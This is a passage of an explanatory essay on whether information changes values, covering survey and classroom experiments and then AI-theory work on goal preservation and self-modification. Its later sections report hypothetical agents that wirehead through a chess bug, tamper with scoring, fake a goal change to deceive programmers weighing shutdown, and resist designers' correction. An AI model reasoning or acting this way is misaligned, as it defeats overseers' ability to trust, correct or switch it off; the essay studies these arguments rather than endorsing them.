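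The difficulty grows if the goal has degrees. Suppose the four old locations were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. De Blanc's map gives the five new ones values of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Spacing the values evenly along the corridor would give 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. Both translations keep the same order and end values. But suppose the agent must choose between location 2 for certain and a gamble with a 0.3 chance of location 5 and a 0.7 chance of location 1. The gamble is worth 0.9 on both translations, while location 2 is worth 1 on the first and 0.75 on the second, so the agent should refuse the gamble on the first and accept it on the second. It already knows everything about the corridor, so more evidence would not help it decide.

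De Blanc's method does choose between them, by finding the map that best preserves the effects of actions and the agent's observations. But this is a standard for good prediction, and it may have little to do with why anyone cared about the old states. The woman who gave up fish could face this problem. Imagine that scientists found that what she calls suffering consists of two processes, one that registers an injury and drives the animal away from it, and another that makes the animal mind. People normally have both, and fish turn out to have only the first. She subtracts 5 for suffering from a dinner otherwise worth 2, so she could translate her goal in at least three ways:

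| What counts as suffering | Utility of the fish dinner |
|---|---|
| The first process alone | −3 |
| Only both processes together | 2 |
| Each process counts for half | −0.5 |

All three are consistent with every judgement she has made about people. A map based on behaviour might lead to the first, because an injured fish struggles much as a suffering animal would. But if she cared about suffering because the sufferer minds it, the fish's behaviour is irrelevant.

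A supporter of the first reading could say that she has value uncertainty, meaning that one of the translations is correct but she doesn't yet know which. That is plausible if her values already contained the answer. By Wentworth and Lorell's test, they did if she would always have said that only minding matters once someone explained the two processes to her. In that case, she translated her goal by finding out what it was. But if her answer would have depended on whether she first heard about an injured fish or about a patient who feels pain but doesn't mind it, there was probably no answer to find.

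In that case, her utility function neither clearly stayed constant nor clearly changed, because the old function fits each of the new ones equally well. The discovery made her choose between them but gave her no reason to prefer any one. The believer may be in the same position if her God had commanded her to be kind, honest and obedient. While she believed, one goal covered all three, and she never had to decide how much each mattered without God.

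## Evidence on whether information changes people's values

The diners, the believer and the police recruit are invented. Researchers have studied real people, either by asking them the same questions over several years or by giving some of them new facts and arguments and comparing them with the rest.

Few of these studies separate beliefs from goals. As with the two women who gave up fish for different reasons, researchers cannot tell from what people eat and what they call wrong whether their beliefs or their goals have changed. To find out, they would need to measure what people believe about fish and how much weight they give to suffering, before and after the change.

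### Do adults change their minds for good?

In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, the view was so rare that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey, dropped the question. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) asked whether public opinion shifts like this because adults change their minds.

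They compared two models. In the active updating model, a person adjusts her last answer in response to what has happened since, and keeps the new view until something else changes it. In the settled dispositions model, she has a baseline acquired early in life. A news story might move her answer this year, but she will tend to return to the baseline by the next interview.

Between 2006 and 2014, the survey's interviewers followed three panels of people, questioning each person three times, about two years apart. Kiley and Vaisey used 183 items about attitudes and behaviour from these interviews. Their test works like this:

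1. Use each person's first and second answers to predict the third.
2. If people update, the second answer already reflects everything that moved them since the first, so the first answer adds nothing to the prediction.
3. If people have settled baselines, the first and second answers are equally good clues to the baseline, so the best prediction uses the average of the two.
4. Estimate how much of the weight belongs on the second answer. This share, φ, is 0.5 if everyone is settled and rises towards 1 if people update.

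In symbols, where a is a constant and b measures how predictable the answers are overall:

predicted third answer = a + b × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

For most items, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of the 183, there was no evidence of updating at all.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257, or 129, should have repeated their new answer at the third interview. In fact, 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change. The true figure may be closer to 37, because 37 people with lasting changes plus half of the other 220 also make 147, but that is still less than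 2%. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, under 1% of people showed lasting change on most items, and no more than 5% did on any item.

The test cannot distinguish a careless answer from a temporary change of mind, so errors push φ towards 0.5 and hide some real updating. It would also miss a change that everyone shared, such as every American moving one step towards approving of something, because the constant a would absorb it.

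In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reanalysed the same 183 questions with a method that uses all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They treated each panel separately, which gave 536 data sets. The settled model fitted better in 71% of these and the updating model in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions, none of them about values: whether people read a newspaper, had a gun at home and went to bars. The gun result suggests that the method works, since a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it.

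### Which opinions changed

Kiley and Vaisey's first study found evidence that people updated their views on all six questions about gay rights. During those years, Barack Obama and other leading Democrats endorsed same-sex marriage, and some leading Republicans began to support it too. People also made lasting changes in which party they supported and how often they went to church. Kiley and Vaisey think such changes last because other people reinforce them. Someone who starts going to church, for example, makes friends there who expect to see her again.

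Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ, at 0.95 in the panel that ran from 2008 to 2012. But the president changed between the first and second interviews, so people were judging a different administration. Questions about whether the government spends too much or too little have the same problem, because the right answer depends on what it is spending now. A person with a constant utility function would also change her answers to these questions.

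A few other changes are harder to explain. Some people permanently changed their views on premarital sex, the ideal number of children in a family, and whether obedience matters more in a child than independent thinking, even though public debate on these subjects had not changed much. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that having children may have caused some of these changes, as we would expect from Paul's account of transformative experience.

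The surveys can't show whether any of these people changed their final goals. Kiley and Vaisey use "updating" to mean any lasting change, whatever caused it. A man who came to support same-sex marriage might have stopped believing that it harms children, come to care more about equality, or followed his party. Stable answers are also ambiguous. One item, on whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who does not work, is largely a question of fact.

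Younger and older people updated by different amounts on 22 of the 108 items that showed any updating, and on most of these the young changed more. For social trust and for whether people called themselves liberal or conservative, there was no evidence of updating after the age of 30. Older people changed more on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children. Many people may not have had to think about that question when they were young.

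### Generational replacement

A country's opinions can change even if adults rarely change their minds, because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Suppose 60% of the oldest fifth of a population oppose interracial marriage, but only 10% of the young people who replace them do. Opposition in the whole population then falls by 10 percentage points, although nobody has changed their mind.

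Kiley and Vaisey think that generational replacement explains most of the recent growth in American support for legalising marijuana. Support for same-sex marriage also grew over those years, but many individuals changed their views on it. Generational replacement is necessarily slow, but the British campaign against the slave trade took twenty years, long enough for a new generation to have played some part.

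A society's goals could therefore change a great deal even if very few adults changed theirs. This is consistent with the view that final goals stay fixed, at least for adults over a few years. But a defender of that view still has to explain why each generation starts with different values from the last. The young might have better information when they first consider a question, or they might absorb the values of their parents, schools and friends without learning anything about what is valuable. The General Social Survey cannot show which explanation is right because it only covers people aged 18 and over.

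### Longer surveys

Four years is a short time to look for changes in values. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) used six longer-running panels from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes and values. He found strong evidence that people change in lasting ways as they move through life, and that the changes depend partly on their earlier experiences. These changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated substantially from year to year.

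The two sets of findings are compatible. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers seemed to disagree because they had asked whether people change rather than how much. Across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, Edelmann and colleagues found that individual change was common but generally small.

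Change was also less common among American college graduates than among people without a degree. If lasting change came mainly from absorbing information, one might have expected the opposite, although graduates may have changed more before they were first surveyed.

*How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports a large study which found that people's values shift in predictable ways as they get older. A 20-year-old may expect to follow this pattern but see no reason to adopt a 60-year-old's values now. They are in the same position as Franklin, who knew that he would prefer different charities once he retired.

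### Teaching students about eating meat

Experiments give better evidence about causes than surveys do, because the researchers decide who receives the information. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,143 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half the students read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, discussed it in class for 50 minutes, and could watch an 11-minute video with footage from factory farms. The others had a similar lesson about giving to charity.

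Of the three philosophers, Cokelet and Singer expected the lesson on meat to make students buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect. In his earlier research, philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, but reported eating it about as often.

The researchers obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43% of the group that had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

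Two other results gave less reason to think that argument changes behaviour. Students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and of the 373 who used it, only about 10% in each group bought a vegetarian or vegan meal. The charity group, who had read an argument against spending money on luxuries, were slightly less inclined to avoid luxuries than students who had not.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, describe a similar experiment by Jalil and colleagues, who taught economics students about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also ran a new experiment. This time everyone in the philosophy courses studied meat ethics, but only half the discussion groups saw the film. The researchers compared these students' purchases with those of 226 students not taking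 the courses.

| Experiment | Students with receipts | Purchases with meat before the lesson | After the lesson | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2020 | 495, including the comparison group | 28% | 25% | 28%, then 29% |
| Jalil and colleagues | 215, including the comparison group | 58% | 54% at first | 65–67% throughout |
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2021, with film | 56 | 30% | 21% | 31%, then 30% |
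| Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2021, without film | 57 | 30% | 25% | 31%, then 30% |

The philosophy figures cover all purchases, including snacks and drinks, while Jalil and colleagues counted lunches and dinners. Neither Jalil's study nor the 2021 one had a perfectly matched comparison group. Still, the differences are all in the same direction and about as large as one could expect from an hour of teaching.

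The reason the students changed is less clear. After the first experiment, Schwitzgebel suspected that social influence had mattered most and rational argument least, according to Scientific American. His co-authors thought reason might have played a larger role. All the teachers who led the discussions on meat were vegetarians.

The second experiment gives some support to Cokelet and Singer. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35% to 51% among students who saw the film and from 37% to 56% among those who did not, so the footage had no detectable effect on their opinions, though it may have had more effect on what they bought. Students agreed more with the article's view if their teacher said they were vegetarian than if the teacher said they ate meat, but both groups moved towards it.

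None of this shows whether the students' final goals changed. Some may have learned how much farm animals suffer and applied a dislike of cruelty they already had. Others may have known about the suffering and become convinced that it outweighs the pleasure of eating meat. The questionnaires covered whether eating such meat is unethical, whether students planned to avoid it, and whether they should feel guilty about it, but not what they believed about the animals' lives, so the experiments could not separate the two explanations.

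The lesson on climate and health is easier to classify. Most students presumably cared about both already, so those who ate less meat because of the lesson had probably changed an instrumental goal. Their meat purchases slowly returned to about the earlier level by the end of the academic year. Conditioning does not predict this return for people who still remember the facts, unless they also discovered that eating less meat was harder than they expected.

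### Conversations on the doorstep

In 2015, the journal *Science* retracted a well-known study reporting that short conversations with canvassers could change people's views on same-sex marriage. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had helped discredit the study, pointed out to Retraction Watch in *Science advances incrementally* (2016) that the retraction left the idea unproven rather than disproven. By then, they had tested a similar method.

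Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, recruited 1,825 registered voters in the Miami area for an online survey that appeared unrelated to canvassing. They randomly assigned each household to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling, and 501 people came to the door. In the conversations about transgender people, which lasted about ten minutes, canvassers asked for the voter's opinion and showed a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked the voter to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see a similarity with transgender people's experiences.

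On a "feeling thermometer" scale, these voters became about 10 points warmer towards transgender people than the recycling group did. For comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference between the two groups of voters was still present three months later and appeared among both Democrats and Republicans.

Three days and three weeks after the conversations, the two groups were equally supportive of a law against discrimination. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition to the question. In the next survey, the group that had talked about transgender people supported the law more, by 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to 3. The groups may therefore have seemed to agree earlier only because they understood the question differently.

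The researchers assigned the conversations at random, so they could show that the conversations caused the change, but not which part of them did. They also did not try to measure factual beliefs and final goals separately. A voter who remembered being treated unfairly may have applied an old objection to unfairness to people she had not thought about before, in which case her final goal would have stayed the same. But she might also have come to care about a group whose welfare had meant little to her, or have liked the canvasser. The effect lasted, but that doesn't show which explanation is right.

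### Facts about inequality

Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of facts more directly in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* They recruited about 4,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and showed half of them information about inequality. Some of it was tailored to their own income. For example, they could see what they would have earned if all incomes had grown at the same rate since 1980. These participants also learned how few people leave estates large enough to owe estate tax.

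The information increased the share of people who called inequality a "very serious problem" by more than 35%, an effect about a third as large as the gap between liberals and conservatives on the same question. The information barely changed people's views on income tax for the rich, the minimum wage or food stamps, but support for raising the estate tax more than doubled. That effect was virtually unchanged when the researchers surveyed the respondents again a month later.

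This is the clearest case in these experiments of a belief changing an instrumental goal. Respondents were very wrong about how many estates owe the tax, and correcting this mistake had a large effect even when the researchers presented the facts less emotionally. Someone who wanted ordinary families to keep their inheritances could have opposed the tax before reading the information and supported it afterwards without changing her final goals.

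The other policies are harder to interpret, because people can become more concerned about a problem and still reject a proposed solution. Suppose a woman values a large fall in inequality at 10, counts the cost of a new tax as 2, and thinks the tax has a 0.1 chance of producing the fall. The tax is worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 to her, so she opposes it. If she came to value the fall at 14, the tax would be worth −0.6 and she would still oppose it. If her values stayed the same but she came to think the chance was 0.3, the tax would be worth 1 and she would support it.

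Follow-up experiments with about 6,000 more people suggest that many respondents were in a similar position. When Kuziemko and colleagues reminded people of lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout, trust in government and support for most policies to help the poor both fell. People's views of how much poverty and inequality existed did not change significantly. In another experiment, showing people what government programmes provide for poor families increased support for most of those programmes. Beliefs about whether a policy will work therefore seem to affect support for it, even when concern about the problem stays the same.

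The experiments do not show whether anyone's final goals changed. A person might call inequality more serious because she learned there is more of it than she thought, or because she now minds a given amount more. The first explanation is simpler, since most of the information was about how unequal incomes are, but the question participants answered could not distinguish between the two.

### The same moral choice on different days

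To interpret a change in people's answers, researchers need to know how much those answers vary without new information. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation for moral choices in *Moral Change or Noise?*, as part of research on training AI systems to follow human judgements.

Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions listed eight features of each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, how much they drank and how many violent crimes they had committed. Each session contained 60 choices. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the features in a different order. The results cover the 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and passed the attention checks.

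On average, people changed their response to the same choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were less consistent when there was a stronger case for each patient.

A person with constant values could produce this pattern if her choices were slightly random. In one of the models that Keswani and colleagues used, each patient has a score, which is the sum of their features weighted by how much the participant cares about each one. The larger the difference in scores, the more reliably the participant chooses the patient with the higher score:

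probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

She chooses A about 95% of the time when it is ahead by 3, but only about 73% of the time when it is ahead by 1. She would therefore seem to change her mind much more often in the second case, even though her weights stayed the same.

Some participants' weights seemed to change. Keswani and colleagues estimated a separate model for each session, and each person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. One group of 147 people was relatively steady in both answers and models, and relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They might have been getting tired or working out what they really thought. Another 153 people were unsteady in both, and the weights they gave the features kept changing. However, 60 choices are not many for estimating eight weights, so some of these shifts may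 be errors in the estimates.

The instability also made people harder to predict. One type of AI model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady one, and its error rate mostly rose as more time passed after training.

The researchers gave participants no new evidence about kidney patients between sessions, so the changes probably didn't come from learning facts. Reflection, tiredness or chance could explain them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why someone's moral preferences changed, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

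### When moral views shape factual beliefs

Giving people accurate facts does not always change what they want. Kuziemko and colleagues describe a 2003 study in which Kuklinski and colleagues told Americans who receives welfare and how much of the federal budget it takes. The participants' initial beliefs were very inaccurate, but correcting them did not change the participants' preferences. Perhaps many of them had never based their opinion of welfare on those beliefs.

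In *What Dilemma?* (2013), the psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto examined whether moral views influence factual beliefs, rather than the reverse. They found that the more people considered an act wrong in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. This was true of both invented dilemmas and real issues such as capital punishment.

That pattern alone could mean that people judge acts by their expected consequences. Liu and Ditto therefore had people read essays about whether capital punishment is right or wrong in itself. The essays contained no information about its benefits or drawbacks, but reading them changed people's beliefs about both.

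In expected utility theory, how much someone values an outcome doesn't affect how likely she thinks it is. Becoming convinced that executions are wrong in themselves is therefore no reason to become less confident that they deter murder. The readers could still have been rational if they treated the essay as indirect evidence, perhaps because they thought that wrong acts usually have bad results. But they might also have wanted to avoid the discomfort of believing that something wrong does a lot of good.

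This makes Duncker's claim that moral differences come from factual ones harder to test. If two societies disagree about both whether a practice is wrong and whether it does harm, the moral disagreement might have produced the factual one.

It also means that adding a question about beliefs to the experiments on meat would not have been enough. If students had left the class believing that farm animals suffer more than they had thought, some might have learned this from the article, while others might have decided that eating meat is wrong and then adjusted their beliefs to match. To separate these two explanations, researchers could give one group only facts about farms and another only arguments that animal suffering counts, then measure beliefs and values in both groups.

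## Whether a rational agent would let its goals change

The students and voters in these experiments did not decide in advance whether their values would change, and some of them might have refused the change if they'd had the choice. According to an influential argument in AI research, an agent that maximises expected utility would nearly always refuse, because it would judge any new utility function by its present one.

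### Gandhi and the pill

*Preference stability*, a page on LessWrong, illustrates the argument with Mahatma Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill people. If he knows what the pill does, he expects that he would commit murders after taking it. He thinks this would be bad, so he refuses.

Suppose Gandhi's utility function subtracts 1 for each murder he commits, and he expects to commit ten if he takes the pill. Taking it then has a utility of −10, and refusing has a utility of 0. After taking the pill he might add 1 for each murder and be delighted with the result, but he makes the choice using his present utility function, so he refuses. In the same way, an AI system that cares only about the number of paperclips would not make itself stop wanting paperclips, because it would then make fewer of them.

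The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applied this reasoning to systems that can rewrite their own software. A better algorithm would help such a system for the rest of its existence, but a small error in its goals could make it act badly, by its present standards, for just as long. Omohundro therefore expects it to study itself carefully, state its goals explicitly and protect them. Otherwise, an agent that loves books might accept an arsonist's suggestion and end up burning them.

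Bostrom thinks that for software agents, keeping the same final goals may be even more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as some copy continues to pursue its goal.

Both allow exceptions. An agent might save storage space by deleting a part of its utility function that is unlikely ever to affect a decision. It might have a goal about its own goals, like Giang, who wished he cared more about frivolity. Or it might change its goals to influence other agents, for example by coming to value revenge to deter attacks.

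### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem. In their model, an agent takes turns with its environment. On each turn it acts, and it can also replace its utility function with another. Each turn has a utility between 0 and 1, and later turns count for less. They compared three ways the agent could evaluate a replacement:

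- A hedonistic agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but does not realise that a replacement would change how it acts.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts that its later self will act on the new one.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to set its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose it gets an average of 0.5 per turn when it tries to win, and would get 0.1 if it stopped caring. If each turn counts for 90% as much as the one before, a steady 0.5 adds up to 5, a steady 0.1 to 1, and a steady 1 to 10.

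| Type of agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent to typing it, so it might do so by accident and start to play badly. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal unchanged.

Everitt and colleagues proved that every later version of a realistic agent acts as well, by the original utility function, as the original agent would have. The proof goes one version at a time:

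1. Assume that the first version acts optimally by the original function.
2. Suppose it could hand over to a successor that would act worse, by that function, after some observation that might really occur.
3. Handing over would then have a lower expected utility than carrying on unchanged, so the first version does not do it.
4. The second version must therefore also act optimally by the original function, and the same reasoning applies to the third version and all later ones.

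A realistic agent can still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for instance to run faster. It needs no special penalty for changing its goals, because those goals already give it a reason not to change them.

The theorem assumes that the agent begins with an optimal policy and knows exactly what each modification would do to it. It also assumes that the agent's utility function applies only to its acts and observations, so the agent can't value having a particular goal. The agent's beliefs must be "modification-independent", meaning that it expects the same observations from an act whether or not it has changed its goals. Everitt and colleagues call part of the result "nearly tautological", since they define a realistic agent as one that maximises its present utility function while foreseeing the effects of changing it.

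The theorem also covers only an agent's changes to its own goals. A realistic agent playing chess might still tamper with the chess program so that it always reports a win. The theorem does not show that real systems will be realistic agents, and Everitt and colleagues warn that designers who ignore self-modification are likely to build one of the other two kinds.

### When other agents can see the goal

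The assumption about beliefs fails if other agents can read the agent's code or infer its goals from its behavior, because they may then treat it differently after it changes its goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an agent in this position would often gain, by its current standards, from changing its utility function.

In one thought experiment, the programmers of a paperclip maximiser of roughly human intelligence fear it and are thinking of turning it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

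Suppose a system cares only about paperclips, and its programmers may switch it off. If it keeps this goal, it has a 0.1 chance of staying on, in which case it will make a million paperclips. If it really changes its goal, it has a 0.9 chance of staying on but will then make only 500,000. Keeping the goal yields 100,000 paperclips on average and changing it yields 450,000, so the system should stop caring only about paperclips. Successfully pretending to change would yield an average of 900,000, so really changing is the better choice only if the chance of fooling the programmers is below one half.

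Miller and colleagues give several other examples:

- **Bargaining.** Two agents must agree on how to split $100, or neither gets anything. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. But if both agents have this preference, both get nothing.
- **Blackmail.** An agent that visibly hates giving in to blackmail is a poor target, so blackmailers are likely to leave it alone.
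- **Enemies.** A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents could make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies might then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal.

In each case, the agent judges the new utility function by its present one, which is the same rule that makes Gandhi refuse the pill. Here, though, adopting the new function serves the agent's present goals better because of how others will respond. Even Gandhi might take the pill if someone who could read his mind would otherwise kill a million people. So the rule does not guarantee that a rational agent's goals stay constant, although these agents change their goals for strategic reasons and learn nothing about what is valuable.

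An agent can approve of each change in a series of such changes and still end up hating what it originally wanted. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser, and each agrees to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, under their shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips.

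It could have prevented this by including a safeguard in the first change, such as a huge penalty for any later change that would be worse by its original function. But the thumbtack maximiser might then trust it less, which would defeat the purpose of the change. An agent much more powerful than everyone else would not need anyone's trust, so it would have little reason to change its goals in this way.

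### Refusing drift and refusing to learn

By Gandhi's reasoning, a person uses her present utility function to decide whether to listen to an argument that might change what she wants. Whether she should listen depends on whether that function already allows for the possibility that she is wrong about what is valuable. If it does not, the reasoning might seem to recommend refusing to reconsider anything.

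The friend from the earlier example is 80% confident that fish suffer but unsure whether animal suffering counts. Eating fish is worth 2 − 4q to her, where q is her credence that animal suffering counts. This time she starts at q = 0.4, so eating fish is worth 0.4 and she eats it. She can read the book about animal suffering, which she has a 0.75 chance of finding convincing if animal suffering counts and a 0.25 chance if it doesn't. Or she can take a pill that will raise q to 0.75 whatever the truth is.

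The book has a 0.45 chance of convincing her. If it does, her credence rises to 2/3, so she gives up fish and scores 0. If it doesn't, her credence falls to about 0.18, and eating fish is worth about 1.27. The pill would make her give up fish for certain.

| What she does | Expected utility by her present utilities and credences |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 |
| Reads the book | 0.55 × 1.27 = 0.7 |
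| Takes the pill | 0 |

She should read the book and refuse the pill, although either could lead her to give up fish. The book is more likely to convince her if its conclusion is true, so reading it helps her get more of what she already cares about, including not causing suffering that counts. The pill has the same effect whether or not animal suffering counts. The argument for protecting goals therefore gives her a reason to refuse value drift and to welcome learning about value.

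That changes if someone builds a machine to choose her dinners and represents her values differently. The machine has one number for the value of a fish dinner, initially 0.4, instead of credences about whether suffering counts. After the machine reads the book, a separate rule replaces this number with about −0.67 or 1.27. If the machine is a realistic agent, it will judge the replacement by its current number. Reading the book creates a 0.45 chance that it will refuse a dinner it now values at 0.4, so reading is worth 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 to it, less than the 0.4 it expects if it doesn't read.

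The machine and the friend would make the same choices after reading the book, but only the friend wants to read it. Everitt and colleagues warn that if designers build a realistic agent whose utility function is replaced as it learns, it will want to turn itself into one that does not learn. It would also resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in its original goals.

An agent that starts out certain of its final goal, such as a paperclip maximiser with no credence in any other utility function, has nothing to learn about value. It would therefore count every change in that goal as drift.

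People often seem happy to let their goals change. Bostrom suggests that this may often be because they don't know exactly what their goals are and want their beliefs about them to improve. But he thinks that people sometimes willingly change the goals themselves. A man who doesn't particularly like children might decide to have a child because he expects to come to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom points out that the man might already value becoming someone who cares about another person in this way, or value the experience of being a parent, which he can't have without the change. In either case, acquiring the new goal serves a goal he already has.

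### Totschnig on full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) rejects the "finality argument", his name for the argument that a rational agent never changes its final goal because doing so would make the goal harder to achieve. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance, but philosophers since Kant have usually meant something stronger, the ability to choose one's own goals. Totschnig argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world could have this ability too.

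He thinks two common objections to the finality argument are inconclusive. One is that people change their final goals, so machines should be able to as well. Defenders reply that many people never had a well-defined final goal, because evolution left them with a jumble of instincts and social influences. The other is that being willing to reconsider one's goals is a sign of intelligence. Defenders reply that this may be true only of human intelligence.

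Totschnig's own objection is that an agent's goals are not separate from its understanding of the world, partly because what a goal means depends on that understanding. If a paperclip maximiser used up all the paper and all the people, it would have to decide whether the objects it was making were still paperclips, since nobody could clip anything with them. Precise technical definitions would not remove the difficulty. The definition of a metre depends on "light", "vacuum" and "second", which depend on scientific theories that might turn out to be wrong. An order that mentioned phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, would be hard to follow today.

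This is the problem of ontological crises again, and it limits what goal protection can achieve. An agent can protect the wording of its goal without being able to predict how it will interpret that wording after a scientific revolution. But the paperclip maximiser has not decided to want something else, and, like Gandhi, it would still refuse a pill that changed its goal. If several interpretations fit its old goal equally well, the finality argument does not help it choose among them.

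Totschnig also considers it incontrovertible that a general intelligence would understand what goals are, including that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it. On this view, it would therefore not pursue just any goal people gave it. If it could find no value behind making paperclips, it would drop that goal and adopt one it considered valid.

This is much less secure than Totschnig suggests. A machine could understand that philosophers find no justification for its goal and still pursue it, unless it also wanted its goals to be justified. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, but he argues that an agent could be extremely good at prediction and planning and still lack some other ability needed to grasp those facts or be moved by them.

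Totschnig's description does fit an agent with value uncertainty. If designers gave a machine the goal of doing whatever is valuable, but it was unsure what that was, it might start by making paperclips and later conclude that they don't matter. But the argument from Gandhi's pill doesn't rule this out, because the machine would be learning about value, as the friend does when she reads the book, and its utility function over combinations of facts and values would stay the same.

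### Why would a mind have a fixed goal?

*Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, raises a more basic doubt. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The post accepts that an agent with a fixed final goal would protect it, but asks why a capable mind should have such a goal in the first place.

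According to nostalgebraist, the usual picture is of a mind with a "wrapper", an outer process that has one final goal, such as "maximise paperclips". The wrapper controls when the mind uses its abilities, such as playing chess, proving theorems and guessing what other people think. Each ability has a smaller goal of its own, because "maximise paperclips" does not help anyone win at chess. Nothing that happens inside the wrapper can ever change the final goal.

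Humans are the best example we have of a general intelligence, and they do not seem to work like this. Their goals often change, and they often welcome the changes. They still became far more capable than other apes, apparently without needing a wrapper. Nostalgebraist thinks the question matters because an AI without a wrapper might be unsure about morality and open to persuasion, as many people are. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* (2022) similarly argues that there is a substantial probability that the aims of artificial general intelligences would change fundamentally during their lifetimes.

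One reply is that inconsistent agents lose out. For example, people with circular preferences may pay for a series of swaps that leaves them where they started. Omohundro expects a system that can examine itself to remove such preferences before competitors exploit them. But a person can have consistent preferences on Monday and different, consistent ones on Friday, so this argument does not show that preferences must stay the same over time. Bostrom also notes that incoherent credences may do an agent little harm if it does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, and the same could be true of changing goals.

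*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* bases its reply on how people train AI systems. The usual methods make many small changes to a system, each of which improves its performance on some fixed measure. This process favours systems that need little further correction, and a system needs less correction if it already acts as the measure requires. Training should therefore push systems towards having a fixed goal, even if none ever fully reaches that state.

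It is uncertain how strong this push is. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post expects it to be tiny compared with the push towards goals that people deliberately specify, because what a system learns depends heavily on its training data. Human evolution also selected for something fairly constant, reproductive success, and it produced people whose goals change.

### Two selves with opposite goals

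Another reply is that an agent whose goals keep changing works against itself, so each of its successive selves has a reason to make the goals stable. For example, a robot that manages a village hall might want the hall to be a library during odd weeks and a gym during even weeks. Each self also cares about what happens to the hall when the other is in charge.

A week as a library is worth 10 to the library self and 0 to the gym self, and a week as a gym is worth the reverse. If half the hall is a library and half a gym, the week is worth 5 to each. Converting the hall costs both selves 3, because it uses money that both would like to save. Leaving aside the cost of setting up each arrangement, these are the values over two weeks:

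| Arrangement | Value to the library self | Value to the gym self |
|---|---|---|
| Each self converts the hall when its week begins | 10 + 0 − 6 = 4 | 0 + 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Half library, half gym, with no more conversions | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Library permanently | 20 | 0 |

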